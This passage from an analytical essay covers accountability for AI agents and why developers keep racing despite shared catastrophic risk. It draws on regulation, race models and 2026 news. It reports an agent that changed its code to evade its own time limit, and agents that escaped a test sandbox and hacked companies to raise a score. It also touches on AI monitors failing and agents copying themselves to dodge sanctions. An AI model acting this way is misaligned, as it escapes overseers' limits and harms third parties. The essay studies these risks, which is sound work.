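In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents. It recommends that firms limit in advance what an agent can do, divide responsibility among managers, technical staff and users, and require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking that approvers are still paying attention. Paying a non-refundable deposit is an obvious point at which to require approval. If the reviewer had to approve five such payments a day instead of checking three hundred, they could spend more than an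 hour and a half on each.

A firm that doesn't know how many agents it has will find it hard to name somebody with authority over each one. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists and used a survey of 370 executives. They found that some companies had let employees without technical training create thousands of agents. Almost all the specialists agreed that firms should begin by listing their agents and who owns each one. The specialists also worried that agents often have the same access as the people who create them, so an employee who isn't allowed to see patients' records could reach them through a colleague's agent. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so had a commercial interest in the answers.

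The British financial industry has much more experience with naming accountable people. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament removed that requirement before it took effect. The reasonable-steps test keeps a manager's exposure to penalties roughly in line with what that manager could control.

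There is some evidence that the rules have changed behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved how individuals behaved. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinion does not show that banks became safer.

A failure at the bank TSB shows how the rules can apply to work done by a supplier. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them properly for some time. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the system's supplier. Abarca could have demanded better evidence that the supplier was ready, so the penalty was for something within his control.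 But it came five years after the failure, and a single case cannot show whether such penalties deter other managers.

A similar arrangement at the importing firm would make the manager answer for the agent's limits, its staffing and the harm it does to suppliers. The reviewer would keep the freeze button and gain the power to delay a whole class of payments, such as first deposits to new suppliers, until the manager had considered the problem. Suppliers could call someone with the power to release their money. Because the manager benefits from the agent's savings, someone outside the purchasing department with no stake in those savings would check a sample of decisions.

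This would work only if the firm gave the manager a large enough budget and the right to withdraw the agent. Otherwise, someone more senior would take the blame without having enough authority over the agent.

### Could the AI agent share the risk?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that bonuses and penalties will work for AI agents as they do for employees, because such incentives rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A developer might be able to build in self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own money could put that money before its user's interests, which is the conflict the incentives were supposed to solve.

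Kolt also argues that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence rather than motivation. An AI customer service agent may give a wrong answer because the situation is unfamiliar, and a fine would not teach it the right answer.

Some failures do not fit either description. Passi and Singh mention a scientific research agent that Sakana AI tested in 2024. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit by changing the code instead of making the experiments faster. It was competent enough to find a way around the restriction, and it had no salary or career to protect. A better remedy would be to put the limit where the agent cannot change it.

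Other AI agents could monitor an agent that works too fast for people to follow. Kolt considers this promising but warns that the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. For instance, if the reviewer's software uses the same model as the payment agent, it may make the same mistake about which ovens are legal.

Some proposals would also give an agent something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, whether or not an AI system is conscious. Its model is the ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay victims if the owner is in another country or hidden behind a chain of companies. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or cancel its registration.

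They also draw on Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a fund for doing business and was liable only up to its value. The modern equivalent would be compulsory insurance or a bond, which is money set aside before the agent starts work.

A bond would help the haulier get paid, but it would usually be the firm's money, so it would put pressure on the firm, not the agent, just as seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner. A bond could even leave the haulier worse off if, like the Roman fund, it capped the firm's liability. With a cap of €5,000, the haulier would bear €15,000 of its €20,000 loss.

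The proposal is more useful for the case that concerns Leibo and colleagues most, an agent whose owner has died, disappeared or cannot be identified. Such an agent could keep running for years if it earned enough to pay for its own computing. A bond would give its victims something to claim, and cancelling the agent's registration could stop it from doing business. Neither measure requires the agent to fear a loss. But the agent might escape by copying itself under a new identity, much as the owners of a failed company can start another one and leave the debts behind. Leibo and colleagues therefore want registrars to verify agents' identities and model providers to refuse service to sanctioned agents.

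Deterring an agent is harder, because the prospect of a loss has to change what it does. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of how nine AI models respond to risk. The models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with two equally likely results, worth ten tokens on average. The researchers estimated the guaranteed amount that each model valued as much as the gamble. Given the spacing of the options, an estimate of about 9.5 is neutral, and a lower one means more caution.

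At first, the tokens had no value. Some models were nevertheless more cautious when they chose for a person:

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine something else. For an AI system, this was either extra computing power or how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness. For a human, it was $10 a token. Eight of the nine models changed their choices, almost always becoming more cautious, but GPT-5.6 did not. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, 18 of them towards the certain amount.

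This is some evidence that describing a consequence can change a model's choices, including when the model itself is supposed to bear it, but not that the models feared a loss. Mikaelson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models treated the stakes as real, and the models may have reproduced the caution that people show in similar situations. Choosing between gambles is also unlike a week of purchasing, in which an agent has to find out what could go wrong before it can be careful.

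An agent could also be more cautious by refusing every unfamiliar supplier. A more useful experiment would give agents realistic purchasing work. It would tell one group that mistakes would reduce their computing power, tell another which people would go unpaid because of mistakes, and tell a third neither. The researchers would then count the bad payments each group made and the good ones it refused.

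## Risks that fall on everyone, including the developers

The developer of the importing firm's agent lost nothing when the haulier's drivers went unpaid. But if AI caused a global catastrophe, its developers would be among the victims. They couldn't pass that loss to an insurer or escape it by moving to another firm. Sharing the risk should therefore be most likely to make people careful in this case.

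Some developers believe they are in danger. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The fear is that much more capable agents could do something similar and nobody could stop them. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept building stronger models.

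### One life against eight billion

The captain of the average ship in Elinder and Erixson's study had an exposed share of 1/686. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the head of an AI company would have a share of about one in 8 billion. That person would still die, so they have a strong reason to be careful, but not nearly as careful as the danger to everyone else warrants.

Suppose launching a new model now, instead of in a year, is worth $50 million to the company's leader and $10 trillion to the world. The leader values their life at $1 billion, and we value each person's life at $10 million. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the highest chance of catastrophe worth accepting.

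| | For the leader alone | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching now | $50 million | $10 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 billion | $80,000 trillion |
| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | 5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |

If the real chance is 1%, a selfish leader has a net gain of $40 million on average, while the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Counting future generations would widen the gap.

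Few people are that selfish. A leader who cared about 100 other people as much as about themselves would accept a risk of only about 0.05%, which is still four times too high. Most of that improvement comes from concern for others, which a person can have without being in danger. Raising the leader's exposure is also impossible, since nobody has more than one life to lose, and the damages would be far too large for a court to collect.

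### When a rival may launch first

The calculation assumes that no catastrophe will occur if the leader waits, so it doesn't apply to a leader who expects a rival to launch anyway.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is a total loss for every team.

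In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability anywhere between 0 and 1. Each team values its own success at 1, and values both a disaster and the other team's success at 0. Both begin with a safety level of 0.8.

If one team cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team makes the same cut. Further cuts remain worthwhile until the safety level reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

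In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the range of capabilities, which was 1 in the example. The enmity *e* is how bad a rival's success would be for a team, from 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
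|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These results come from a simple model and are not forecasts, but they show that teams can run a large risk of disaster even when all of them would suffer it. Exposure still matters, though. People who expect to die in a disaster should much rather lose the race than have one happen, so their *e* should be low. With five teams, the danger disappears once *e* falls to 0.2.

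Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or also its rival's. A team has more reason to cut corners if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows its rival is close behind.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe may not affect the decision to launch. Suppose, whichever of two developers launches, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them $100 trillion. Launching costs $0.1 trillion, and a safe launch earns the winner $1 trillion and the other developer nothing.

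| What happens | Expected result for the developer |
|---|---|
| It launches first | 0.9 − 10 − 0.1 = −$9.2 trillion |
| Its rival launches first | −$10 trillion |
| Nobody launches | 0 |

Launching first is $0.8 trillion better than letting the rival launch first. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, launching first would result in −$99.2 trillion and letting the rival do so in −$100 trillion, and the difference would still be $0.8 trillion.

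Shared fate can speed up the race. If the developer thinks its rival's launch would carry a 15% risk, letting the rival go first costs it $15 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Launching first is then $5.8 trillion better, and this advantage grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium".

The argument holds only if the rival will launch no matter what the developer does. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can keep holding back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of going first. In that model, the two sides are still deciding whether to race, while in Tan's the race has already begun.

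Events in 2026 fit neither model perfectly. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's models after a dispute over safety, and that OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department's classified networks hours later. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, even though Anthropic said its own models did not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. The two companies would suffer equally in a global catastrophe, yet they made different decisions. OpenAI's caution also had limits, as it began training a more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan, and released Astra six days later.

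### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Even developers who cared only about the common good could launch a dangerous system by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits determines whether the action is taken.

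Suppose a launch would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and launches if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would launch about 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one launches is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

Fear of dying doesn't remove these errors, because every developer already believes it is making the safe choice. It might reduce them by making developers check more thoroughly. If all five developers halved their typical error, the chance of a launch would drop to 11%. A majority vote would reduce it to 3%, even if none of them became more careful. But real developers hire from the same universities and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes, and a vote would then help less.

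A vote among developers would also leave out people who thought the technology too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem and mention the option of including everyone the decision affects.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse applies to rational decision-makers. A rational developer that sees four others holding back would treat their restraint as evidence of danger. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers. But that record is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because people had to survive the mavericks' mistakes to learn from them.

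### The case for letting developers decide

Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they test models nobody else has seen. Several also believe they are safer than their rivals. Tan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned competitors. A developer could add that it would never risk its own staff's lives.

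That last argument is weaker than it seems, because rivals can make it too, and at most one developer can be the safest. A developer's willingness to launch shows that the risk is acceptable to someone who expects profit, fame or the satisfaction of winning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a better reason to continue. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI systems. But he warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in the same essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

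Others accept a large risk because they expect people to die because of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and ageing. If success raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching would increase life expectancy overall as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

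Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom often finds that a short delay is best, but the best length depends on who is choosing. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would be 5% in ten years, and that each person has a constant yearly risk of death until the launch. A healthy person with an average of 60 years left can expect about 1,120 years of life from launching now and 1,135 from waiting. A sick person with an average of 10 years left can also expect 1,120 from launching now, but only about 500 from waiting, because they will probably die before the launch. The two want different launch dates even though both would die in a catastrophe and both believe the same things about AI. So a developer who shares the risk may still want a different launch date from other people.

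The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses the operation, but a developer would be operating on 8 billion people without asking most of them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said he would not endorse this view all things considered.

### What employees said in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

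In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that its staff understood the risks but were racing to beat rivals because they thought none would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees of AI companies are more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building.

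The most serious report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came out on 24 November and drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

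OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also said, correctly, that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies were taking a test, so a decision not to release them would not have prevented the attack.

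Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, their warnings are more credible than reassurances would be, because delays could reduce the value of any shares they own.

The reports are weaker evidence about how exposure to the risk affects developers. Employees and executives would die in the same catastrophe, so shared risk cannot explain why they disagree. Differences in their jobs, information and financial interests are more likely reasons. The companies were also holding back their strongest models, which is a form of care, but they could have done so because they feared lawsuits, regulators or a ruined reputation. Researchers can't compare these developers with a group that would survive a global catastrophe, because no such group exists.

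A rule that bound every developer would change the incentives more than additional fear could. The two developers who each expect the other to launch now face a choice between −$9.2 trillion and −$10 trillion, and under the rule their result would be zero. A developer that broke the rule would be creating a new danger, so its own exposure to that danger would again give it a reason to stop. Trustees with no shares in a company can't achieve this, because they can restrain only that company. According to Nolan, Pachocki has supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

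A badly designed pause could be worse than none. Bostrom warns that it might push development into secret programmes or towards less scrupulous developers, and that enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control. Inspectors would need to detect secret training, because a developer that suspected its rival of cheating would again be under pressure to compete.
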